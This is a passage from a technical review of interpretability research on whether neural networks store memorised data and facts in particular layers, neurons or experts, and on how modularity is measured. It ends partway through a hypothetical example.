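Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, created memorised exceptions by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in a training set. Many researchers had thought that networks memorise such exceptions in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- **Gradient accounting:** For each layer, they measured how strongly the clean and the mislabelled images pushed the weights to change during training. The mislabelled 10% pushed about as hard as all the clean images together, and usually in nearly the opposite direction. But no layer stood out as receiving more of its push from the mislabelled images.
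- **Layer rewinding:** They took a finished network and put one layer's weights back to an earlier stage of training. Rewinding the last layers, even to a stage when the network had learned few of the wrong labels, did little harm to its memory of them. The layers that did matter varied between network designs, and were similar for clean and mislabelled images.
- **Layer retraining:** They reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on clean images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them.

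Retraining is the most persuasive of these tests. If a network still gives a wrong label after one layer is reset and retrained without that label, the other layers must hold enough information to produce it. If the wrong label doesn't return, the test is inconclusive, because the layer may have been essential or retraining may have found a different solution.

Maini and colleagues found no memorising layer, so they looked for memorising neurons. They silenced the most important neuron for an image, then the next most important, and so on until the network changed its answer. In convolutional layers, they silenced whole channels, each the output of one filter. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones. The important neurons and channels were spread over several layers in both cases, but silencing those for a mislabelled image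 did less harm to the network's answers on other images than silencing those for a clean image.

This shows that recall of an exception depends on a few neurons, but the exception needn't be stored only in them. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", everything else the network has learned about cats favours the answer "cat", so a small disturbance may be enough to bring that answer back. The small number of neurons could therefore partly reflect how fragile the memory is, rather than how compactly the network stores it.

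Maini and colleagues then tried to choose where the memories would go. Ordinary *dropout* silences random neurons during training. In their version, *example-tied dropout*, a fixed share of neurons is always active, and each training image also has a small set of the remaining neurons that are active only when that image comes up. The always-active neurons see every image and can learn general rules, while an image's extra neurons can learn what is peculiar to it. After training, the researchers silenced all the extra neurons:

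| Training images | Wrong labels recalled | Clean training images correct | New images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The networks forgot nearly all the wrong labels and became slightly more accurate on new images, but they lost some accuracy on clean training images, especially in CIFAR-10. Most of the clean images whose labels they forgot were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original data, so the extra neurons had also memorised some correct answers that the general rules didn't cover.

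With example-tied dropout, designers can make a network store its exceptions in chosen neurons. This doesn't show that ordinary training does the same, and a comparable network with ordinary dropout still recalled 99.5% of the wrong labels. It is harder to separate memorised material in a network that wasn't trained to keep it apart, for example by using the curvature of the network's error.

### Memorised paragraphs

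In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied verbatim memorisation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model whose training text is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from that text, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them. They compared these 442 paragraphs with 12,422 others for which its output differed from the original within about ten tokens.

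Changing one token in the opening could ruin the model's recitation of a memorised paragraph. In one example, replacing the word "email" with a random token reduced the exact match by 45 tokens, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the model had to start reciting. On average, however, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt this way than non-memorised ones.

The researchers then calculated how sensitive each paragraph's continuation was to each weight. For memorised paragraphs, more of this sensitivity was in the lower layers, and one attention head in layer 1 stood out. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", so it may help the model recognise which paragraph it is reading instead of storing the words that follow. Stoehr and colleagues describe memorisation as spread over many layers and components. When they swapped activations between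 inputs, different components stood out.

To test whether the sensitive weights matter, they trained the model to forget memorised paragraphs while keeping its other continuations the same. The training minimised

*−L_memorised + D_KL*

where *L_memorised* is the model's error on a memorised paragraph and *D_KL* measures how far its predictions on other paragraphs have moved from the original ones. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget more than changing all the weights did, and did less damage to the other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. Recitation clearly depends on the selected weights, but the other paragraphs still suffered somewhat, so these weights also do other work. Replacing a paragraph with a different version was harder than making the model forget it.

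### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers often break a layer's activity into interpretable pieces by training an extra network called a sparse autoencoder. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the MLP layer's own key-value pairs are almost as interpretable as those pieces. This supports Geva's description of what neurons respond to, but an interpretable neuron doesn't necessarily store a fact.

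*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applies the idea of knowledge neurons to a model that takes images as well as text. Silencing the neurons its method identified suppressed the target knowledge more than silencing those from an earlier method, but it also disturbed other knowledge more. Like Dai's original result, this shows that particular neurons matter for recall.

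Later editing methods can change thousands of facts in a model. ROME's successor, MEMIT, can write in up to 10,000, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). A newer method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions that a sample of existing facts doesn't use. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits in each of several models. The new answer became more likely than the old one in over 99% of cases in the three models from the original study, and in 99.8% in the newer Qwen2.5-3B.

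In the same study, the method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their MLP layers differ from the kind it was designed for. After 5,000 edits, the score fell to 48–49% in all four models tested, about what we'd expect if they had no preference between the old answer and the new one. After only 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out a software fault. Researchers can therefore write thousands of facts into a few MLP layers of some models, but the facts aren't as independent of everything else as entries in a database.

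The best recent evidence about where recall happens comes from *masked diffusion models*, language models that start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it hasn't seen the whole of a name until the name's last token. That alone might explain why tracing picks out this token. In a masked diffusion model, every token can draw on the text on both sides, so even the first token of a name can use information from the rest of it.

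Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary models of similar size. All four had the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The LLaDA result matters more because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of one of the ordinary models. A separate test that disabled MLP layers pointed to the same region.

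Recall seems to be more spread out in the diffusion models. Restoring the site recovered a smaller share of the lost probability, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Like Meng and colleagues, they had to restore several neighbouring MLP layers at once to see much effect, since each layer contributes little. The evidence therefore points to a range of layers but can't tie a fact to a single layer.

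Park and Jo then wrote new facts into the models with MEMIT. In the diffusion models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in early-to-middle layers, a location that partly overlapped with the traced site. Edits with one-token answers succeeded in both kinds of model, but longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. This was because of how the edits were prepared, not where they were made. Park and Jo had prepared each edit with the whole answer blank, but a diffusion model filling in "Inter Miami" may reach a stage where only one word is missing. When they included such partly filled answers in the preparation, they recovered most of the lost performance.

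## The view that stored knowledge has no single place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested individual facts and found almost no relationship between the layer a fact traces to and the layer where it is easiest to rewrite. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the two should match, so a fact that traces to layer 5 should be easiest to rewrite in layer 5. Much of the case for giving facts a location rests on an agreement between averages. In GPT-2 XL, the average fact traced to the middle MLP layers, and ROME, which rewrites one fact in one layer, also worked best near there on average.

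Critics of localisation accept that all of a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, but they doubt that a given fact or text has a part of the network to itself, whether a layer or a handful of neurons.

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. The researchers gave each fact two scores at each layer they tested. The first is the indirect effect (*IE*) from causal tracing, as a share of the probability that the noise removed:

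*T = IE / (P_normal − P_corrupted)*

The second measures how far an edit at that layer raises the probability of a new, false answer, as a fraction of the greatest possible rise:

*R = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)*

For example, if an edit raised the probability of a false answer from 0.02 to 0.99, *R* would be about 0.99.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range that editing methods usually change.

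The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. These figures somewhat understate how useful tracing could be, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving hardly any variation within most layers to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing score never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

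Edits to the same fact in GPT-J score highly at many layers, including 5, 9 and 13, so a successful edit can't prove where the fact was stored. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running total. They think many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. They admit that this is odd, because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so the layers can't be interchangeable.

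Meng and colleagues therefore lose the confirmation they took from editing, but the middle MLP layers may still be where many facts are stored.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

If an edit replaced a stored fact, anything that follows from that fact should change too. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test in which researchers edited a model to give Harvard instead of Trinity College as the university a man had attended, then asked which city he had studied in. In tests of this kind, edited models gave the implied answer about 50% of the time. When the question only reworded the edited fact, they gave the new answer about 90% of the time.

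Niu and colleagues added two tests, using ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. At least 96% of the edits succeeded on the edited prompt, but the models did much worse when a prompt reversed the fact or used a synonym. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

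The reversal test is weaker evidence against ROME than it seems. The edited model completed the prompt "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which would still be true if Rome were the capital of both countries. A model might also store the two directions of a fact separately, so that rewriting one would leave the other unchanged. The synonym test is stronger evidence. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for a toothache, tooth pain and odontalgia. The edit didn't carry over to all of these wordings, as we'd expect if ROME overrides a fact for one phrase and leaves the old knowledge in place.

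This evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main editing methods still write to early MLP layers. The researchers made 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When they made the edits one after another, two leading methods broke down after about 2,000, and the model's general language ability collapsed too. The model still worked after all 10,000 edits if they were calculated together. The collapse of heavily edited models therefore seems to come largely from the way successive changes build up, and is poor evidence about where facts are stored.

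### Grammar in two neurons

Niu and colleagues also applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun, and looked for the neurons behind the right choice. The search identified one neuron for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another for every pairing with "these" or "those". Silencing the second neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely as well.

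It also made "scattered" less likely. The word usually comes before plural nouns, though English grammar doesn't require this ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities in how words occur together, and that these don't amount to knowledge of grammar or of facts. Editing the neurons also had a limited effect, lowering BERT's accuracy on the agreement test from 100% to 94.8% in the worst case.

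The small number of neurons is expected, given how the search sets its cut-off. The search found the same neuron for every plural pairing, which is a real finding but doesn't count against storage in neurons, since a network could store both grammar and facts there. The stronger objection is that a neuron tied to particular word combinations can be at most part of the knowledge of a fact, if knowing a fact requires being able to state it in varied wordings.

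### Planted memories

A localisation method is easier to judge when the storage location is already known. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) wrote new information into a small set of a model's weights and checked whether each method could find them. They also ran the methods on texts that models had memorised during ordinary training. Nobody knows where those texts are stored, so in this second test they removed the neurons each method chose and observed the effect.

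*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but that removing these neurons often affects the model's memory of other texts too. Tests with planted memories show that the methods can detect compact storage when it exists. But the experimenters chose where to put those memories, so the tests can't show whether ordinary training produces compact storage.

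Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, took a similar precaution before looking for memorised exceptions in language models. They studied four 12-layer models with roughly 110 to 160 million parameters on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label and trained the model until it had learned them. They then had four ways of finding the layers responsible:

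- **Swapping:** replace some layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.
- **Retraining:** reset some layers and retrain them on clean examples, as Maini and colleagues did.
- **Gradients:** measure how much each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- **Probing:** train a small classifier to tell from a layer's activity whether an example has a wrong label.

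In a trial run, training on a task with wrong labels could change only two layers. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified one of those two as the most important layer, but gradients and probing did so only a little over 60% of the time. The weakness of gradients also matters for the work of Stoehr and colleagues, who relied on them to place memorised paragraphs mainly in the lower layers.

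When every layer was free to learn, no single layer was responsible for the memorisation. Changing one layer undid less than 15% of it in most combinations of model and task. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, undoing all of it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Their measurements of the layers' activity show that a mislabelled example starts out among the examples of its true class and drifts a little towards the wrong class at each layer, which may explain why the memorisation is spread across layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the drift in all 12 tasks, while replacing the top six did so in only a few.

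The lower layers mattered more overall, but the later layers contributed more to memorisation on tasks where the model generalised better. Dankers and Titov caution that they measured mislabelled examples as a group, so memorisation could look spread across layers even if one example depended mostly on layer 2 and another on layer 9. They think this is unlikely, because changing any one layer should then have restored more of the true labels than it did.

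### Reciting a text with ordinary language skills

The most radical claim comes from Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), who argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a model partly reconstructs a memorised text using the same abilities it uses to write any other text, so there may be no separate store.

The researchers took partly trained models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public, and continued training them. The *treatment* model was trained on the usual data with some new passages repeatedly mixed in, while the *control* model was trained on the usual data alone. Any difference between the two models must come from those passages.

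Later checkpoints of a model memorised longer passages than earlier ones. Ordinary passages were also easier to memorise than the same passages with their tokens shuffled, in all but one comparison. If memorising were like filing a text under a unique label, shuffled text should have been at least as easy to memorise, because its unusual combinations of tokens make good labels.

In a model with 160 million parameters, the control could predict about 25% of the tokens in the memorised passages, though it had not been trained on them. *Guess or Recall? (2025)*, which studies larger Pythia models, likewise concludes that models simply guess a significant share of the text that people can extract from them.

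For the other 75%, Huang and colleagues moved activity from the treatment model into the control model. They wanted to know how much of an MLP layer's contribution to the next memorised token depends on what its own weights learned from the passages. They calculated

*R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)*

where each *p* is how often the control model produces the memorised token. For *p_out* it receives the output of the treatment model's MLP layer. For *p_in* it receives only the input to that layer and processes it with its own weights. For *p_none* it receives neither, just the rest of the treatment model's activity at that point. If the three rates were 50%, 35% and 10%, *R* would be 25/40, or about 0.63, and the control's layer could do nearly two-thirds of the work without having seen the text.

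*R* was above 0.5 in most layers, for both attention and MLPs. A high *R* means that a layer didn't need to learn the passage, because its input already carried the necessary information. *R* was only about 0.3 in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which Huang and colleagues say probably store memorised information. They stress the high values, but the low ones matter as much. High values in most layers and low values in a few early ones are roughly what partial localisation would look like.

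They also disturbed the model's activity on the opening of a passage, one position and layer at a time, and found that many later tokens stayed the same. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket and not on the prompt. This is weaker evidence for reconstruction, because a model reciting a passage also receives the words it has just generated as input, and those may be enough to produce the next ones.

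Finally, they tested three methods for making GPT-Neo 125M forget memorised passages. One was the sparse fine-tuning that Stoehr and colleagues had used. After the forgetting, they prompted the model with the original opening, with longer or shorter versions of it, and with versions in which they had replaced a word with a similar one:

| Method | Original opening | Longer or shorter opening | Similar word |
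|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the error) | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

(Average number of tokens recited correctly, out of 50.)

With the first two methods, the share of passages that could be extracted in full rose from 22% to 56%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers tried about a thousand altered openings per passage and counted the best result, but one success is enough to show that the passage is still in the model. Removing neurons prevented extraction better, but the model then often produced repetitive text.

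### Facts known in one language but not another

The newest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses a known fault in language models, which may answer a question correctly in English and Romanian but incorrectly in Bengali. Because the question means the same in each language, experts that are more active when the answer is right may be the ones that help recall the fact.

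They studied two models from 2025, GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion. Each has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers asked hundreds of factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and recorded how heavily the model used each expert. They ignored the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the wording, and any expert that was prominent for many different questions. They also subtracted each expert's average use in each language. From the rest, they picked up to 25 experts per question that the model used significantly more in the languages where it answered correctly. Then they switched those experts off and asked again:

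| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts switched off, on average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Switching off experts chosen for a different question did little more harm than switching off random ones, so the experts chosen for a question are largely specific to it.

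This result can be read as support for either view. About 0.3% of the experts had a large effect on a single fact, but they were scattered fairly evenly over the layers, and more than half of the correct answers stayed correct when they were switched off. GLM-4.5-Air lost the fact in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the models have alternative routes to the same fact, partly because switching off experts occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one. Encouraging a model to use the chosen experts in the languages where it had failed didn't help, so they aren't sufficient for recall. They may support a step in retrieving the fact rather than store it.

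The method works only for facts a model knows in some languages but not others. Among those, facts the model knew in more than 80% of the languages were much harder to disrupt. Better-known facts, such as the capital of France, may therefore be spread more widely across the model than these figures suggest.

### Scattered but still small

Those who believe in localisation can accept most of these results, because a fact can be spread over several parts of a network and still occupy a small fraction of it. Suppose a fact depends on ten neurons, each in a different layer of BERT. Resetting any one layer would remove only one of them, so a layer-by-layer test would find the fact spread over most of the model. Yet ten neurons are less than 0.03% of those in BERT's MLP layers. Maini and colleagues had already described memorised exceptions as confined to a few neurons spread across layers, and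 Meng and colleagues never tied each fact to one layer.

This answers Dankers and Titov well, because their smallest unit was a whole layer. It works less well against Chang and Huang, because the neurons or weights in a small set must also be specific to the memory. Removing neurons often disturbed other memorised texts, and after sparse fine-tuning a slightly different prompt could still recover some passages.

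A small fraction of a network can also be a very large number of weights. Experts hold about 95% of the parameters in GLM-4.5-Air, so 20 of them contain roughly 350 million weights, nearly three times as many as all of GPT-Neo 125M. Those weights could store a great many facts. Without an agreed limit on size, the claim that knowledge is confined to a small fraction of a network would be very hard to refute.

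### An experiment that could decide

The two views make different predictions about weights, but most of the experiments so far have intervened on activations, on whole layers or on facts that an experimenter wrote in. A better test would start with Huang's pair of models. Researchers would train the treatment model on invented facts, each in many wordings and several languages, and on invented passages to be memorised word for word. The control model would see neither. They would then rank the weights by their importance to one fact, using only half of the wordings, and make two exchanges:

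1. Copy the top-ranked weights from the treatment model into the control model, and check whether it gains the fact.
2. Copy the same weights from the control model into the treatment model, and check whether it loses the fact.

They would repeat both exchanges with 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the weights, each time testing the held-back wordings, the reversed fact, its consequences and the other invented facts. If knowledge is localised, exchanging a fraction fixed in advance, say 0.1%, should transfer most of a fact in both directions without disturbing the other facts, wherever in the network those weights are. If it is distributed, recall should change only gradually as the fraction grows, and any exchange large enough to move one fact should disturb many others.

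Both exchanges are necessary because they can give different results. A fact with a backup copy might transfer in the first exchange and still survive the second, while a fact that relies on changes elsewhere in the network might fail to transfer in the first but disappear in the second. Exchanging equally large changes in randomly chosen weights would show how much damage comes simply from mixing two models.

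The test would also need several training runs from different random starts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that most studies of a network's mechanisms look at one finished model, and that even broad findings can change with the random start. Different runs could well store the same fact in different weights, which wouldn't count against localisation, but the number of weights a fact needs should stay the same. Facts added late in training may also be stored differently from those present since the beginning, so some of the invented facts should be in the data from the first step.

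## Which measurements should decide whether a network is modular

Researchers who disagree about whether networks are modular have often measured different things. Han and colleagues counted the neurons that tasks share, Saha and colleagues looked for separable subspaces, and Bhandari and colleagues compared whole blocks of weights. In an older line of work, researchers look only at the wiring, not at tasks.

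### Two scores for wiring

A graph is a set of points joined by edges. To measure how well a graph divides into groups, network scientists often use *Q*, a score that Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed:

*Q = Σ_c [L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)²]*

*m* is the number of edges in the graph, *L_c* is the number inside group *c*, and *d_c* is the number of edge-ends at the group's points. The squared term is the share of edges we'd expect inside the group if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. *Q* is zero if the groups contain no more edges than we'd expect from this random rejoining.

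Two triangles joined by one edge form a network with 7 edges. These edges have 14 ends, 7 in each triangle. If each triangle is treated as a group, *Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.357.

The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, uses the edges that leave each group, *W_c*:

*n-cut = Σ_c W_c / d_c*

For the triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.286. Modular graphs have a low n-cut but a high *Q*. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge-ends that lead out of it, here 1/7.

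If we put all six points into a single group, *Q* falls to 0, but the n-cut also falls to 0, which is its best possible value. Researchers who use the n-cut therefore have to fix the number of groups beforehand. In a neural network, the points are neurons, and researchers add up the absolute values of the weights instead of counting edges.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the n-cut to small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of images and gradually deleted 90% of the weights. They then divided each network into four groups with *spectral clustering*. This method calculates a few coordinates for every neuron, so that strongly connected neurons are close together, and then groups nearby neurons.

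For comparison, they made 320 copies of each network with the weights in every layer shuffled at random, and clustered those too. A network passed only if its n-cut was lower than that of all 320 copies.

| Training images | Average n-cut | Average for shuffled copies | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
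| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than every one of their shuffled copies. Even the Fashion-MNIST result is small in absolute terms. On average across the four groups, about 47% of a group's connection strength leads out of the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The researchers call the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Training clearly arranged the weights non-randomly, but the groups were far from separate.

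### Why the baseline matters

Shuffled copies are a better comparison than untrained networks because shuffling keeps every weight's value, including the zeros, and changes only its position. Deleting weights accounts for most of the reason the trained networks look much more modular than untrained ones, which had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. When the researchers trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn, deletion lowered the average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09, about the same as in the shuffled copies.

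A stricter version of the shuffling test keeps the same connections deleted and shuffles only the remaining weights. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks shown in the paper still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled copies, so the pattern of deletions doesn't explain the whole effect.

In another experiment, the researchers used only 3,000 random images, few enough for a network to memorise the labels. All ten networks that memorised them passed the shuffling test, by about the same margin as the Fashion-MNIST networks. Random labels contain no natural subtasks, so a network can have clustered weights without dividing its work in any way a person would recognise.

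The team later replaced this study with two fuller ones. The first, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes *absolute* clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from *relative* clusterability, which compares the n-cut with that of shuffled copies. The two measures can give conflicting results. Adding a training penalty on the n-cut lowered its average from 10.02 to 8.93 (with 12 groups and no deleted weights), but the shuffled copies averaged 8.14, and only one of the ten networks passed the comparison with its shuffled copies. Presumably the penalty had changed the sizes of the weights so that almost any arrangement of them would look clustered. The paper describes the penalised networks as more clusterable in both senses, but its figures support this only for networks with deleted weights.

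The result also depends on the number of groups. With two groups, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passed. With four, 7 of the 10 MNIST networks passed, and with seven or ten, all 10 did.

Filan and colleagues also checked whether the scores reflect a real division of work. They trained some networks on images of two different digits, with the last digit of their sum as the answer, and others on images of two matching digits. Adding different digits should favour processing the two halves of the image separately. The adding networks had higher relative clusterability, but not higher absolute clusterability, so the difference appeared only in the comparison with shuffled networks.

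The effect also appeared in six large image classifiers from three well-known families, each of which had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Medium-sized classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 usually failed the test unless the researchers had used dropout and deleted weights.

### Whether the clusters do coherent work

Strong connections within a group of neurons don't show that the neurons do anything together. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons into clusters, some based on weights and others on correlated activity. They tested whether the neurons in each cluster work together by comparing the cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

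Silencing a few of the clusters greatly reduced accuracy, but silencing many of the others had little effect. More clusters than expected did unusually large damage when silenced. In several networks, though, the typical cluster was no more important than a random group, and in ResNet18, a common image classifier, it was slightly less important.

The researchers also generated an image for each group that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. In most networks, a single image could excite a real cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related features. The result is less surprising for clusters made from correlated activity, since neurons that tend to be active together are likely to respond to the same image. The clusters made from weights are better evidence, and in the large ImageNet classifiers they did about as well as those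 made from activity.

However, the clusters didn't match categories. If one cluster handled dogs, silencing it should harm recognition of dogs much more than recognition of trucks. In nearly every comparison, silencing a cluster spread the damage across categories at least as evenly as silencing random neurons did, and often more evenly. Hod and colleagues point out that their method can't identify what a cluster does, and recommend it for finding groups of neurons that deserve closer study.

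### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Two neurons may seem to belong together because the same inputs excite them, or because they affect the output in the same way. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared these two ideas in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. One of their input-based measures of similarity is

*S_ij = |mean of (h_i − h̄_i)(h_j − h̄_j)|*

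where *h_i* is neuron *i*'s activation on an image and *h̄_i* is its average over all images. One of their output-based measures is

*S_ij = |mean of Σ_o (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j)|*

where *y_o* is the network's score for digit *o*. This is large if small changes to the two neurons have similar or exactly opposite effects on the scores. For each of eight such measures, the researchers grouped the neurons in a layer so as to maximise *Q*.

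Measures of the same kind mostly agreed on the groups, but input-based and output-based measures hardly agreed. For example, if two neurons both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9, an input-based measure would group them and an output-based one might not. The disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Two teams could therefore find modules in the same layer but draw the boundaries in different places.

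Lange and colleagues also found that dropout can produce a high *Q* without modules in the ordinary sense. It raised *Q* more than any other setting they varied, because it turned neurons into near-copies of each other. They had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. The duplication may explain an odd result in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, where 9 of 10 CIFAR-10 networks passed the shuffling test when trained with dropout, compared with 1 of 10 without it. Lange and colleagues also doubt that *Q*'s baseline suits their purpose, since randomly rejoining edges makes sense for connections but not obviously for similarities.

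### Modules found without choosing the tasks

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for modules in language models without deciding in advance which tasks to compare. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 7,000 prompts from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. Their method ignores the categories and sorts both the MLP neurons and the prompts into *K* modules. It tries to maximise *ξ × B*, where

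*ξ = Σ_k Σ_(i,j in k) A_ij / Σ_k n_k s_k*

*B = K / Σ_k [1 / (n_k s_k)]*

*A_ij* is how strongly neuron *i* responds to prompt *j*, relative to that neuron's usual response. Module *k* contains *n_k* neurons and *s_k* prompts. *ξ* is high when neurons respond strongly to the prompts in their own module. *B* favours modules of similar size. Without it, the search can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that gives the best score, does the same with each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

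When the 3-billion-parameter model was divided into ten modules, they included modules for algorithmic programming, mathematics and physics, writing, role-playing, and translation and linguistics. With twenty, programming split into more specialised modules, such as one for analysing and debugging code, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Neurons in the algorithmic programming module were most common in layer 23, while neurons in the module for simple queries were concentrated in layers 1 and 2.

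A language model wrote these labels after reading the prompts that most strongly activated each module. Some labels describe a type of prompt rather than a skill. In one set of five, for example, one label is for short, direct queries and another is for text in languages other than English.

The modules contain information about the task. A simple classifier using the average activity of 15 modules in the largest model could assign new prompts to the seven categories with 82% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. But modules from a standard clustering method reached 79%, so the new method improves accuracy only slightly.

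Yu and colleagues' method can't show that the modules are separate, because its rules place every neuron in exactly one module. It would also return ten modules from a network that had none. They report no ablations and no comparison with untrained or shuffled networks, so their modules still need testing.

### What each test can miss

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss | What can mislead it |
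|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clustering | Whether strong connections stay within groups | Modules that share neurons | Redundant copies of neurons |
| Selectivity | Which neurons respond more to one task | Neurons that every task needs | Responses that the network doesn't use |
| Overlap of important neurons | Whether tasks depend on the same neurons | A few shared neurons that are essential to both tasks | Unreliable lists for tasks the model can't do |
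| Ablation | Whether losing a part harms one task and spares another | Functions with a backup elsewhere | Activity outside the network's normal range |
| Fitted subspaces | Whether a rotation or linear map separates two functions | Separations that need a non-linear map | Information that the network doesn't use |

The tests can give opposite results for the same network, as with the two neurons from the opening section, whose activations are *g + m* and *g − m*. Neither neuron is selective, and the lists of important neurons for grammar and for meaning would be identical, but a rotation of the activations separates the two functions perfectly.

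Ablation should count most, but it can only test the parts that researchers propose as modules. This is why Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation in their tanh network when they ablated fitted subspaces but not when they ablated groups of neurons.

### How one network can get opposite verdicts

A hypothetical model has 10,000 neurons and does two tasks. Each task depends heavily on 10 neurons of its own and slightly on 490 neurons that both tasks share.

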